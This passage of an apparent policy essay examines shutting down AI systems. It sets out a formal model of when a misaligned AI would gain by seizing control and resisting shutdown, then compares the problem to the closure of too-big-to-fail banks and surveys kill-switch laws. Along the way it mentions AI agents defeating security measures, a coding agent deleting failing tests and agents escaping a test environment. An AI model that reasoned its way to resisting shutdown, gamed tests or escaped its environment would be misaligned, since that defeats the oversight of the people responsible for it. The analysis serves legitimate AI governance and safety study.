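A threat works only if obeying it is safer than defying it. Schelling describes an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. An AI that expects people to shut it down whatever it does could be in a similar position.

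Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when such an AI would gain by seizing control. The AI earns 1 in each period that it runs, and values a reward one period later at γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is slightly below 1. In each period, there is a chance s that people shut it down permanently. If it cooperates, it can expect rewards worth:

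1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

If it seizes control, it gives up the first period's reward and pays a one-time cost K, but nobody can ever shut it down. Its rewards are then worth:

γ/(1 − γ) − K

With γ = 0.99 and s = 1%, cooperating is worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − K. The AI gains by seizing control if K is below 48.75, or almost 49 periods' worth of reward. The table applies Saklakov's formulas to other values of s:

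| Chance of shutdown in each period | Value of cooperating | Seizing control pays if K is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.8 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | It never pays |

The safer an AI is from shutdown when it obeys, the less it gains by resisting. False alarms, in which humans shut down an obedient AI by mistake, therefore do a second kind of harm, because an AI that expects them has less to lose by resisting.

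Saklakov assumes that seizing control always succeeds, which makes it look much more attractive than it would be. If a failed attempt instead left the AI with nothing, then at s = 1% even an attempt with no other downside would be worthwhile only if the AI had about a 51% chance of success (50.25/99). At s = 0.1%, it would need about a 92% chance. Saklakov also assumes that the chance of shutdown stays the same however the AI behaves. People can deter defiance better by making shutdown likely after it and very unlikely otherwise.

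Saklakov then lets people choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, he finds no stable peace, because people who foresee an attack will shut the AI down before it can act. This assumes that they could manage without the AI. People who depended heavily on it might foresee an attack and keep trusting it anyway.

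Schelling's analysis of mutual fear is more encouraging. In his example, each side values peace most and a successful surprise attack half as much. Each side also has some known chance of attacking for no good reason. If both chances are below 50%, both sides hold back, and if either is above 50%, both attack. A small risk that people will shut down an obedient AI by mistake therefore need not start a fight. But Schelling assumes that the two sides know each other's chances and that both prefer peace, and people can't be sure that either assumption holds for a misaligned AI.

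### Bargains and assurances

People could also offer an AI something for obeying. If compliance earns it a reward of B, defiance pays only when:

r < (G − B)/(G + D)

With G = 1 and D = 9, a reward of 0.5 halves the chance of shutdown needed to deter the AI, from 10% to 5%. A bargain could therefore help people whose threats are only half believed. But Schelling points out that a promise has to be kept when it succeeds, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it fails, so people would have to keep rewarding the AI for as long as it obeyed. An AI that knew people rewarded obedience would also have a reason to seem more dangerous than it was.

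Potapov's *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (2026) replies to Saklakov with a much larger bargain, in which an AI could gradually build its own industry in space, perhaps on Mars, where it would need neither air nor farmland. For a long time, it would depend on factories on Earth for its most complex parts, so a fight with humans would cut off its supplies. As it became self-sufficient, the chance of a shutdown would fall without a fight. Potapov argues that even an AI that cared nothing for people could find early cooperation the quicker route to independence.

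The argument is useful because it shows that an AI could resist shutdown without attacking people. But Potapov gives no calculations to support it and expects the project to take decades or even a century, so it would do little for an AI that expected to be shut down next year. The bargain would also end with an AI that nobody could switch off, and if that AI was misaligned, people would have helped it escape.

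Each side would also find it hard to trust the other. Potapov accepts that people might stop cooperating if they became more afraid, and that the AI might be unable to prove it wouldn't exploit a chance to take over. Schelling notes that companies benefit from the right to be sued, because nobody would lend to a borrower who could freely break a promise. An AI can't sue people for breaking a bargain, so it would have to rely on their reputation or on a series of small exchanges.

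People could more simply promise that a shutdown would be temporary, storing the model's weights and restarting it if an investigation cleared it. This would weaken the threat, because an AI that expected to run again would lose less by being stopped. If D fell from 9 to 1, the chance of shutdown needed to deter a small violation would rise from 10% to 50%. But the AI would also have less reason to strike first. The threat would be unlikely to deter an AI that could gain 1,000 by taking over even without the promise, so people would lose little by making it.

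## Banks that were too big to fail, and what they show about AI

Governments have long had the power to close failing banks and regularly use it on small ones. When a large bank fails, they often rescue it or find it a buyer instead. Economists call a company too big to fail if closing it would harm so many others that the authorities save it, even though the law lets them close it. Official inquiries into these rescues have published what regulators knew, what they feared and which plans they had ready, so bank closure is the best-documented example of a power that people had but often could not use.

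### Continental Illinois

In 1984 Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest bank in the United States. It had grown quickly by lending to companies, especially in oil and gas. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and takes over banks that fail, tells the bank's story in *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*.

Regulators had two chances to act early. In the late 1970s Continental's profits looked excellent, and a Federal Reserve governor, Charles Partee, explained that being tough with banks that were making good money "is just not going to be acceptable". By 1982 Continental was losing heavily on loans it had bought from a failed Oklahoma bank. Two senior regulators urged its directors to change the management and the lending policy. The FDIC's chairman, William Isaac, recalled the directors replying that this would finish the bank "and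 you will be to blame". The regulators did not insist. Isaac said it took "real gumption" to accept that responsibility when nobody knew what would happen.

In May 1984, rumours of bankruptcy led foreign depositors to withdraw their money, and within days Continental had to borrow $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve. Regulators arranged $2 billion in new capital and promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, although the law insured only the first $100,000 of a deposit. They searched for a buyer for two months and found none. The FDIC then bought $4.5 billion of bad loans, put in $1 billion and took 80% of the company. It replaced the top managers, and the shareholders lost almost everything. The FDIC therefore considers "too big to liquidate" a more accurate term than "too big to fail".

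The regulators mainly argued that closing Continental would bring down other banks. Nearly 2,300 banks had money in Continental. For 66 of them, this was more than their entire capital, and for another 113 it was at least half. Congressional staff objected that the argument overstated the danger because it ignored deposit insurance and what the banks would recover from the sale of Continental's assets. Isaac replied that the FDIC had never expected all of them to fail, but that small banks would probably have lost more than $1 billion and waited a long time for the rest of their money.

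The cost of closure was real, but the best-known figures exaggerated it. Part of the cost came from poor preparation, since the FDIC had no system that could have paid off Continental's depositors in a reasonable time.

As an experiment, the FDIC closed 13 smaller banks in 1983 and 1984 in a way that made large depositors bear some of the loss. It had hoped to do the same at banks of every size, but gave up the idea after the rescue of Continental Illinois. Todd Conover, who supervised national banks, told Congress that the government would not currently let any of the 11 largest fail, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Critics quoted in Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* warned that such banks could now borrow more cheaply than their rivals and would take more risks.

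### A law that tried to make closure automatic

Regulators also let many smaller banks stay open during the 1980s, hoping they would recover, and the losses often grew. In 1991 Congress tried to take away some of that discretion, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *FDIC Chair Discusses Three Financial Crises and Lessons for the Future* explains.

The new law restricts a bank more harshly as its capital falls. Capital is what remains of a bank's assets after subtracting its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors do. According to the FDIC's history of deposit insurance, a bank whose capital falls below 2% of its assets faces closure unless it corrects the problem within 90 days. The aim was to close banks before their capital ran out.

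The law also required the FDIC to handle each failure in the way that cost its insurance fund least, which usually means that large depositors lose money. But it allowed an exception when following that rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board have to recommend the exception, and the Treasury Secretary has to approve it after consulting the President.

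At first the law seemed to work. Uninsured depositors went unprotected in 19% of bank failures and rescues between 1986 and 1991, and in 62% between 1992 and 1994. But no very large bank failed in the second period.

Large banks failed in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) counts six uses of the exception in the 1991 law, five of them during the 2008–2009 crisis. One was a partial guarantee of $306 billion of assets at Citigroup, then the third-largest US bank. The guarantee never paid out, and the government made money on it. The law thus made regulators stricter with small banks, where strictness did little wider damage, but let them avoid being strict where the damage would have been greatest.

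### Lehman Brothers and AIG

Lehman Brothers was an investment bank, so the 1991 law did not cover it. Regulators spent a weekend in September 2008 trying to find it a buyer. When the last candidate dropped out, Lehman filed for bankruptcy with more than $600 billion in debt. A day later, a fund that had lent to Lehman could no longer repay its investors in full, and people pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds.

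That same day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage investments. The Fed demanded almost 80% of the company in return.

Officials later said they had no legal way to save Lehman because it lacked enough collateral for a loan. The economist Laurence Ball examined the records for *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) and concluded that Lehman had enough. He blames political pressure against another bailout, and thinks officials underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do. If Ball is right, Lehman was the opposite of the German gas case, in which Germany overestimated the cost of stopping and held back.

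Nobody knows how much of the crisis Lehman caused. The United States had been in recession since December 2007, and AIG's losses had other causes. Officials also remained willing to close large banks. Ten days after Lehman's bankruptcy, regulators closed Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets and is still the largest US bank ever to fail. The difference from Lehman was that Washington Mutual had a buyer, JPMorgan Chase, which took over its branches and deposits immediately at no cost to the deposit insurance fund.

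### The reforms after 2008

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave regulators a procedure for closing companies like Lehman, called orderly liquidation:

1. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC recommend it, each by a two-thirds majority. For some kinds of company another agency replaces the FDIC.
2. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, decides that the company is failing and that an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger financial stability.
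3. If the company's directors object, a federal judge has 24 hours to rule.
4. The FDIC takes over, removes the managers responsible and keeps essential businesses running, if necessary in a temporary "bridge" company. Shareholders and creditors bear the losses.
5. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury in the meantime. If selling the company's assets does not raise enough to repay the loan, other large financial companies have to pay the rest.

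Regulators have yet to use this procedure.

The same law requires large banks to write "living wills", plans for their own bankruptcy. Each bank has to list its essential services, show which parts of the company they depend on, and explain how it would sell or close the rest without a rescue. If regulators reject the plan, they can demand more capital, restrict the bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks. Four soon fixed the problems, but Wells Fargo did not, so regulators barred it from certain kinds of expansion until the following year, a penalty that hurt the bank and hardly anyone else.

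A third reform makes large banks issue bonds that regulators can turn into shares, a step known as bail-in. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 80 in deposits, 15 in such bonds and 5 in capital. It then loses 8, which uses up the capital and leaves the bank short by 3. Over a weekend, the regulator wipes out the shareholders, cancels the bonds and gives the bondholders new shares. The bank reopens with assets of 92, deposits of 80 and capital of 12. Depositors lose nothing, and the bondholders own a bank worth 12 in place of bonds worth 15. In an international group, the regulator usually does this only at the parent company, so that the subsidiaries abroad can keep operating.

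All three reforms try to lower the cost of letting a bank fail by keeping its services running while its owners and lenders lose their money.

Economists have tried to measure the result from what banks pay to borrow. Lenders accept lower interest if they expect a rescue. A bank that borrows $500 billion at 0.3 percentage points below the normal rate saves $1.5 billion a year. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund estimated that this hidden subsidy was worth between $15 billion and $70 billion a year to large US banks in 2011 and 2012, and between $90 billion and $300 billion to large euro-area banks. The ranges are wide because nobody can observe what lenders would have charged if they had expected no rescue. The US Government Accountability Office, using many models, found that the advantage was large during the crisis but had shrunk or reversed by 2013.

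Lenders' expectations can also be wrong. Wall (2016), in *Notes from the Vault*, points out that Congress had already tried to end too big to fail in 1991, and that many people doubted its 2010 attempt had succeeded. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the policies of the world's main financial regulators, was more favourable in 2021. It found that large banks had far more capital, that the subsidy had shrunk but not disappeared, and that the benefits of the reforms exceeded their costs. But the board was judging its own policy, and no bank of global importance had yet failed under the new rules.

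### March 2023 in the United States

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets and mostly served technology investors and the companies they fund. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. By the end of the next day, customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion and asked for another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

The automatic trigger of 1991 had given no warning because it depended on Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital, which appeared to be plentiful. If a bank intends to keep a bond, accounting rules let it value the bond at roughly what it paid. At the end of 2022, the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank valued this way were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a gap almost as large as its capital.

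On 12 March, regulators used the exception to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, including those with far more than the insured $250,000. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC collected from other banks. Few people had thought either bank was too big to fail. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) explains that regulators worried less about the two banks' size than about how many other banks had similar customers and losses.

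The authorities closed both banks, and shareholders lost their money, but the authorities would not let the losses fall on depositors. The Congressional Research Service says they may have prevented a wider run, but also that other banks might have coped by themselves. As with most shutdowns and rescues, nobody can check what would have happened otherwise.

### Why Switzerland did not use its plan for Credit Suisse

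Credit Suisse was one of about 30 banks that regulators considered important to the global financial system. It had lost its customers' trust through years of scandals and losses. In October 2022, customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day, and a second run began in March 2023, a few days after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had spent months preparing a bail-in of Credit Suisse with its American and British counterparts. The order was ready to sign by the evening of Saturday 18 March. On Sunday, the government announced instead that UBS, the other large Swiss bank, would buy Credit Suisse.

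| | The prepared plan | The sale to UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth 3 billion francs |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds (about 16 billion francs) | Lose everything | Lose everything |
| Holders of other loss-absorbing bonds (over 50 billion francs) | Become the new owners | Keep their bonds |
| Swiss state | Guarantees central bank loans of 100 billion francs | Gives the same guarantee and covers up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses |
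| Credit Suisse | Reopens with new managers and a capital ratio of about 44% | Becomes part of UBS |

According to the Financial Stability Board, Swiss officials doubted that the plan would solve the actual problem, a lack of confidence in the bank. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements when customers fled, so extra capital might not have brought them back. Officials also feared that imposing losses on bondholders, a week after American banks had failed, could spread the crisis. A Swiss expert group interviewed foreign regulators and private institutions, and most thought that risk was considerably less serious than the officials did.

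Turning bonds held by Americans into shares also raised legal doubts, because it counts as a sale under US securities law. FINMA had worked out a way to comply, but the US regulator could not approve it in advance, and its staff expected difficulties.

The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) adds that Switzerland had prepared too late. FINMA and the central bank had wanted a law by 2018 that would let the state guarantee emergency loans to a failing bank. The government adopted only an outline in 2022, and had to create the guarantee by emergency decree during the crisis. Ministers did not hear what each option might cost until 18 March, the day before they had to decide, and then only verbally.

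The committee also found that FINMA had unintentionally hidden the warning signs. In 2017 it allowed Credit Suisse's parent company to leave a drop in the value of its subsidiaries out of its capital figures. Without that concession, the parent's reported capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by autumn 2022, well below the legal minimum. That would have given FINMA grounds to demand more capital while investors might still have provided it.

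FINMA told the Financial Stability Board that it would have carried out the plan if UBS had not bought Credit Suisse. But after 79 hearings, the parliamentary committee could not establish which option the authorities would have chosen, and concluded that they had apparently not agreed on one.

The Financial Stability Board argues that the episode shows its rules are sound, because they gave the Swiss a workable alternative. That reading is generous, since regulators had worked on this kind of plan for more than a decade and preferred another solution the first time they could have used it on a bank of this importance. The preparation may still have improved their bargaining position. On the Sunday morning, officials told Credit Suisse's chairman that the bank would have to close unless it reached a deal with UBS, and the two banks had a deal by the afternoon.

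The sale also cost the federal budget nothing in the end. The state and the central bank made 257 billion francs available and lent 168 billion, and UBS gave up the guarantees within five months. But the sale used up Switzerland's fallback, because no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy UBS, whose balance sheet is now about twice the size of the Swiss economy.

Reform has been slow. In August 2026, more than three years after the sale, the government began consulting on a bill that would let FINMA intervene earlier and fine banks. The Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) says the bill would also set stricter requirements for banks' failure plans and make emergency loans easier to obtain. A separate bill concerns UBS's foreign subsidiaries. According to the Federal Department of Finance's *Too Big To Fail*, the government wanted UBS to back the full value of these subsidiaries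 with its own capital, so that losses abroad would not weaken the parent. In September the upper house of parliament voted for 90% (Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate votes for 90% CET1 capital backing for UBS* (2026)). In November a lower-house committee supported the same figure, which *Lex UBS* (2026) calls another setback for the bank.

The United States has changed less. A new law requires the regulator of a failed bank to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank, but regulators can use the exception as before.

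### Prosecuting large banks

Size can also protect a bank from criminal charges. In December 2012 HSBC admitted that it had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. It paid $1.9 billion, and the US Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if the bank reformed. The following March, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because charges might harm the national or even the world economy.

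Two months later, Holder said that people had misunderstood the remark and that no bank was "too big to jail". He said prosecutors would bring a case if they could prove a crime. But in 2016 the Republican staff of a House committee published internal documents showing that prosecutors had recommended charging HSBC and that their superiors had overruled them, partly out of concern for the financial system.

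Prosecutors had reason to be careful. In 2002 they charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice over its work for the energy company Enron. The firm employed about 28,000 people in the United States and collapsed within months. The Supreme Court later overturned its conviction.

The fear turned out to be at least partly wrong. Credit Suisse and the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to crimes in 2014, as did several other large banks in 2015, and none collapsed as a result. Prosecutors had asked regulators beforehand whether banks that pleaded guilty would lose their licences, and regulators let the banks keep operating. This limited the damage from a conviction enough for prosecutors to seek one, but it also made conviction a milder punishment.

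### A bankrupt AI company and a stopped AI system

The banking cases are relevant to two different AI problems, a developer that runs out of money and a model that people want to stop. A developer can go bankrupt while its models keep running. Suppose an AI company earns 20 a year from customers, spends 12 on running its models and 10 on training new ones, and owes its lenders 15 a year. It loses 17 a year and goes bankrupt. A new owner that buys the models without the debts, and trains no new ones, makes a profit of 8 a year. Customers might notice only the change of owner. US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court sorts out its debts, so the service need not be interrupted. The service would be in danger only if customers paid less than the models cost to run.

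The banking reforms don't help when the model itself is dangerous. They protect a bank's services by giving them new owners, but a misaligned model would be just as misaligned under a new owner. A regulator can remove a reckless banker while payments continue, whereas the dangerous part of an AI system may be the same model that does the useful work. An orderly transfer is therefore a good way to handle a developer's bankruptcy, but it can't keep services running when the model they depend on has to be shut down.

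People arguing about bailouts can easily confuse the two problems. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a conference that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for loans for AI infrastructure. OpenAI had by then committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. After an outcry, Friar said she had chosen the wrong word and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout, saying that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. Altman agreed that governments should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories.

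Sacks's argument is good if a single developer fails, but weaker if all the developers run short of money together. That is plausible because they depend on the same investors and many of the same suppliers. On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq share index fell by 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. Falling share prices make it harder for developers to raise the money they need. If loans to data centres went bad on a large scale, a government might have to rescue the lenders, but it could do that without rescuing any AI companies.

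A bailout could still weaken control over AI by giving the government a financial interest in keeping a model running. The official with the 6% threshold, for example, would lose 0.1 by ordering a stop and 2 in a disaster. Suppose the government has guaranteed the developer's debts, and a shutdown would bankrupt the developer and add 0.9 to the official's loss. The threshold rises to about 63%. If the disaster would also bankrupt the developer, the guarantee adds to the expected loss from waiting too, and the threshold is 40%. But a government that rescues a company can set conditions. When regulators rescued Continental in 1984, they replaced its top managers, which its directors had refused to do two years earlier.

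Some regulators have begun to treat technology suppliers as important to the financial system. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 companies as critical suppliers to the EU's banks and insurers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. Britain has a similar law, and in January 2026 a parliamentary committee urged the government to start applying it to major AI and cloud companies.

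These rules are mainly meant to keep services running, and regulators responsible for a service's reliability may not want anyone to stop it. But supervisors would at least learn how many banks rely on the same model, which they need to estimate C. After Continental's collapse, officials and Congress were still arguing over a similar number.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Banks are unusually fragile because they lend out most of the money that their customers can demand back at any time. Even a sound bank can fail if enough people expect it to, so preparing for a closure in public is dangerous. In late 2022, the Swiss finance minister gave colleagues no documents about Credit Suisse for fear of leaks. Credit Suisse passed up emergency loans three times that autumn, partly because of how borrowing would look.

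When AI users hear about plans for a shutdown, some will arrange a fallback, and each one who does makes the shutdown less harmful for everyone else. Regulators could therefore rehearse closing an AI service openly, though the developer's investors might be alarmed. Bank regulators can hardly do this with a bank in trouble, because depositors who heard about it might withdraw their money and make the trouble worse.

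In another way, shutting down an AI is harder. Once regulators take over a bank, they control it. Bankers do resist beforehand, as Continental's directors did, and the Swiss committee found that the government had softened its rules for large banks over the objections of FINMA and the central bank. But a bank has no goals apart from those of the people who run it, and regulators can dismiss those people. A misaligned AI might keep resisting even after its developer had agreed to shut it down.

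Central banks can also create money, which is most of what a failing bank's customers want. The Swiss central bank lent Credit Suisse tens of billions of francs within days. Nobody can create a replacement for an AI system that way. Copying another model costs almost nothing, but running the copies takes chips. If the stopped model had been doing 40% of all AI work, the remaining models would need two-thirds more computing capacity to take over.

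Bank regulators also have the advantage that markets close on weekends. US regulators had from Friday to Sunday to arrange the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, and the Swiss had to finish before markets opened on Monday. A hospital that runs on AI treats patients all weekend, so it has no similar pause in which to arrange a shutdown.

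## Laws that require a shutdown capability

Since the financial crisis, large banks have had to plan how they would close while keeping payments and deposits running. Laws on shutting down AI mostly deal with the narrower question of whether a developer can stop its own model. They contain less about when anyone should do so, and even less about the hospitals and companies that would have to manage without the model.

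In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button for certain uses of AI and includes a separate power over general-purpose models. The U.S. Congress is considering the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that would let the federal government order a shutdown.

| Law | Who must be able to stop what | Who could order a stop | What would justify it |
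|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers: their largest models, including during training. Cloud companies: the computers that such developers rent | The developer, or a court | Conditions the developer wrote down beforehand |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | The user's own staff: an AI system in a high-risk use | The user | A reason to think the system presents a risk |
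| EU AI Act, Article 93 (since August 2026) | No specific capability | The European Commission | A finding that it is "necessary and appropriate" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | The largest AI companies: models they offer to others | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already occurred |

### California's vetoed bill and the laws that followed

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions of it, as long as the developer controlled them. The definition did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

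Including training in the shutdown requirement was important, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. For example, the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach had no customers.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out computing power to have an off switch for any machines that a customer of this size used to train or run its models. A second switch is useful if the developer refuses to act or has lost control of its own systems. But the bill left it to the cloud companies to decide whether to use the switch.

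No official could have ordered an emergency shutdown. Each developer would have described in a safety plan the conditions under which it would shut its model down, in effect choosing its own threshold probability. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fine would have been $10 million.

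One clause addressed the cost of stopping, C, by requiring a developer carrying out a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A careful developer might have warned power companies first or stopped the model in stages. But the clause applied only once a shutdown was under way, when it would be too late to build a fallback. The bill did not require developers to find out in advance which power companies or hospitals relied on their models. A developer that did not want to lose income could also have cited the clause as a reason not to stop.

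Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not single out the shutdown requirement in his veto message.

A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It kept SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers and its requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but dropped the shutdown requirements for developers and cloud companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety plans and incident reports and does not require an off switch. The version that the legislature passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed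 the ban.

The AI break-ins of summer 2026 changed Newsom's mind. On 18 September he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which mentions AI agents that worked alone and together to defeat security measures. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how the law could require a kill switch, and that he had suggested a special session of the legislature. He also wants companies to report more kinds of incident. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so they might not have had to report break-ins like the summer's.

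CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out that the order does not require anyone to build a switch. *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (Kay, 2026) raises the possibility that a switch is not technically feasible. Feasibility depends on the model. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours, so a developer can clearly stop a model that runs on the developer's own service and does not resist. Nobody has shown that they could stop a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

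Newsom then appointed four outside advisers. One of them, Jason Goldman, says in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) that the order addresses "whether a model can be reliably shut down", which is a question about formal leverage. Newsom had also just signed SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. If California does require an off switch, these organisations could check that it works, but not whether anyone would be willing to use it.

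### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and parts of critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Suppliers must design these systems so that whoever oversees them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". A system that handles a hospital's drug orders, for example, might finish any order in progress and lock the records, but the hospital would still have to treat its patients without it.

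Unlike SB 1047, this gives the switch to the user's staff, who are likely to see the harm first and to know what would be lost by stopping the system. Article 26 requires users to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If a user has reason to think that a system presents a risk, meaning more danger than is reasonable and acceptable, the user must suspend the system and tell the supplier and the authorities.

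A legal duty to shut an AI down takes some of the blame off the person who orders the shutdown. With such a duty, the director of the six hospitals could have told her staff that the law required it. But the duty has no exception for cases where C is high, so she would probably have had to shut the AI down however much harm her staff expected. Users who cannot manage without their AI would also have a reason to avoid learning anything that might require them to shut it down.

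Hospitals and employers do not have to follow these rules yet. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act's stop button was not designed for an AI that resists shutdown. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the Act requires a means of safe deactivation but does not address the risk that a system escapes human control. They consider it debatable whether such measures would work in practice.

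The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

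The Commission can request safety measures for a model only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the EU as a whole. Withdrawing the model is a much harsher step, yet the clause on withdrawal requires only that it be necessary and appropriate. In practice, the Commission would still need strong evidence, because EU courts require officials to act proportionately. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent. The Commission could remove a model from the European market but could not stop it from running elsewhere.

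### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill applies only if the computing power used to develop the AI system is worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

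It is unclear what "such technology" means. If it means each model separately, a new model would be exempt for at least the rest of its first calendar year, because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, would not have counted until 2027 at the earliest. If it means all of a company's large models together, the largest developers would be covered from the day they released a new one. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle the question, because it would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after.

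Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

1. Stop the model from producing output.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use.
4. Shut it down completely.

The third ability could matter most in practice. For example, DHS could require a company to block requests to write malicious software while other uses continued. That would lower C and therefore the threshold probability. The list does not include training, and a company that offered its models to nobody would not be covered. SB 1047 was broader in this respect because its duties began before training.

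Unlike SB 1047, the act would let the government give the order. The Secretary of Homeland Security could do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- the AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
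- it conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- people lose control of it, which includes any case where it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The government could not act on a forecast. If tests showed that a model on sale could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the Secretary could not use this power until something happened outside the tests, however strong the evidence was. Japan's prime minister had the Hamaoka nuclear plant closed because seismologists expected an earthquake. Under a rule like this one, he would have had to wait for the earthquake. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, says the bill lets the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the text mentions credible risk only in a list of what DHS should consider when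 writing its rules.

However, three of the four kinds of incident require no damage, and the last is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work is pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, and developers see this behaviour often. The bill also sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's decision. The main limit is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a deleted test could hardly justify a worldwide shutdown.

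### The exclusion for testing

An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this exclusion is a problem because the Hugging Face breach began inside one of OpenAI's tests and involved an unreleased model.

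The bill might still cover the breach. It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also on sale. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers could argue that the phrase includes everything that follows from a test. The four incidents Anthropic found in its own records raise the same difficulty.

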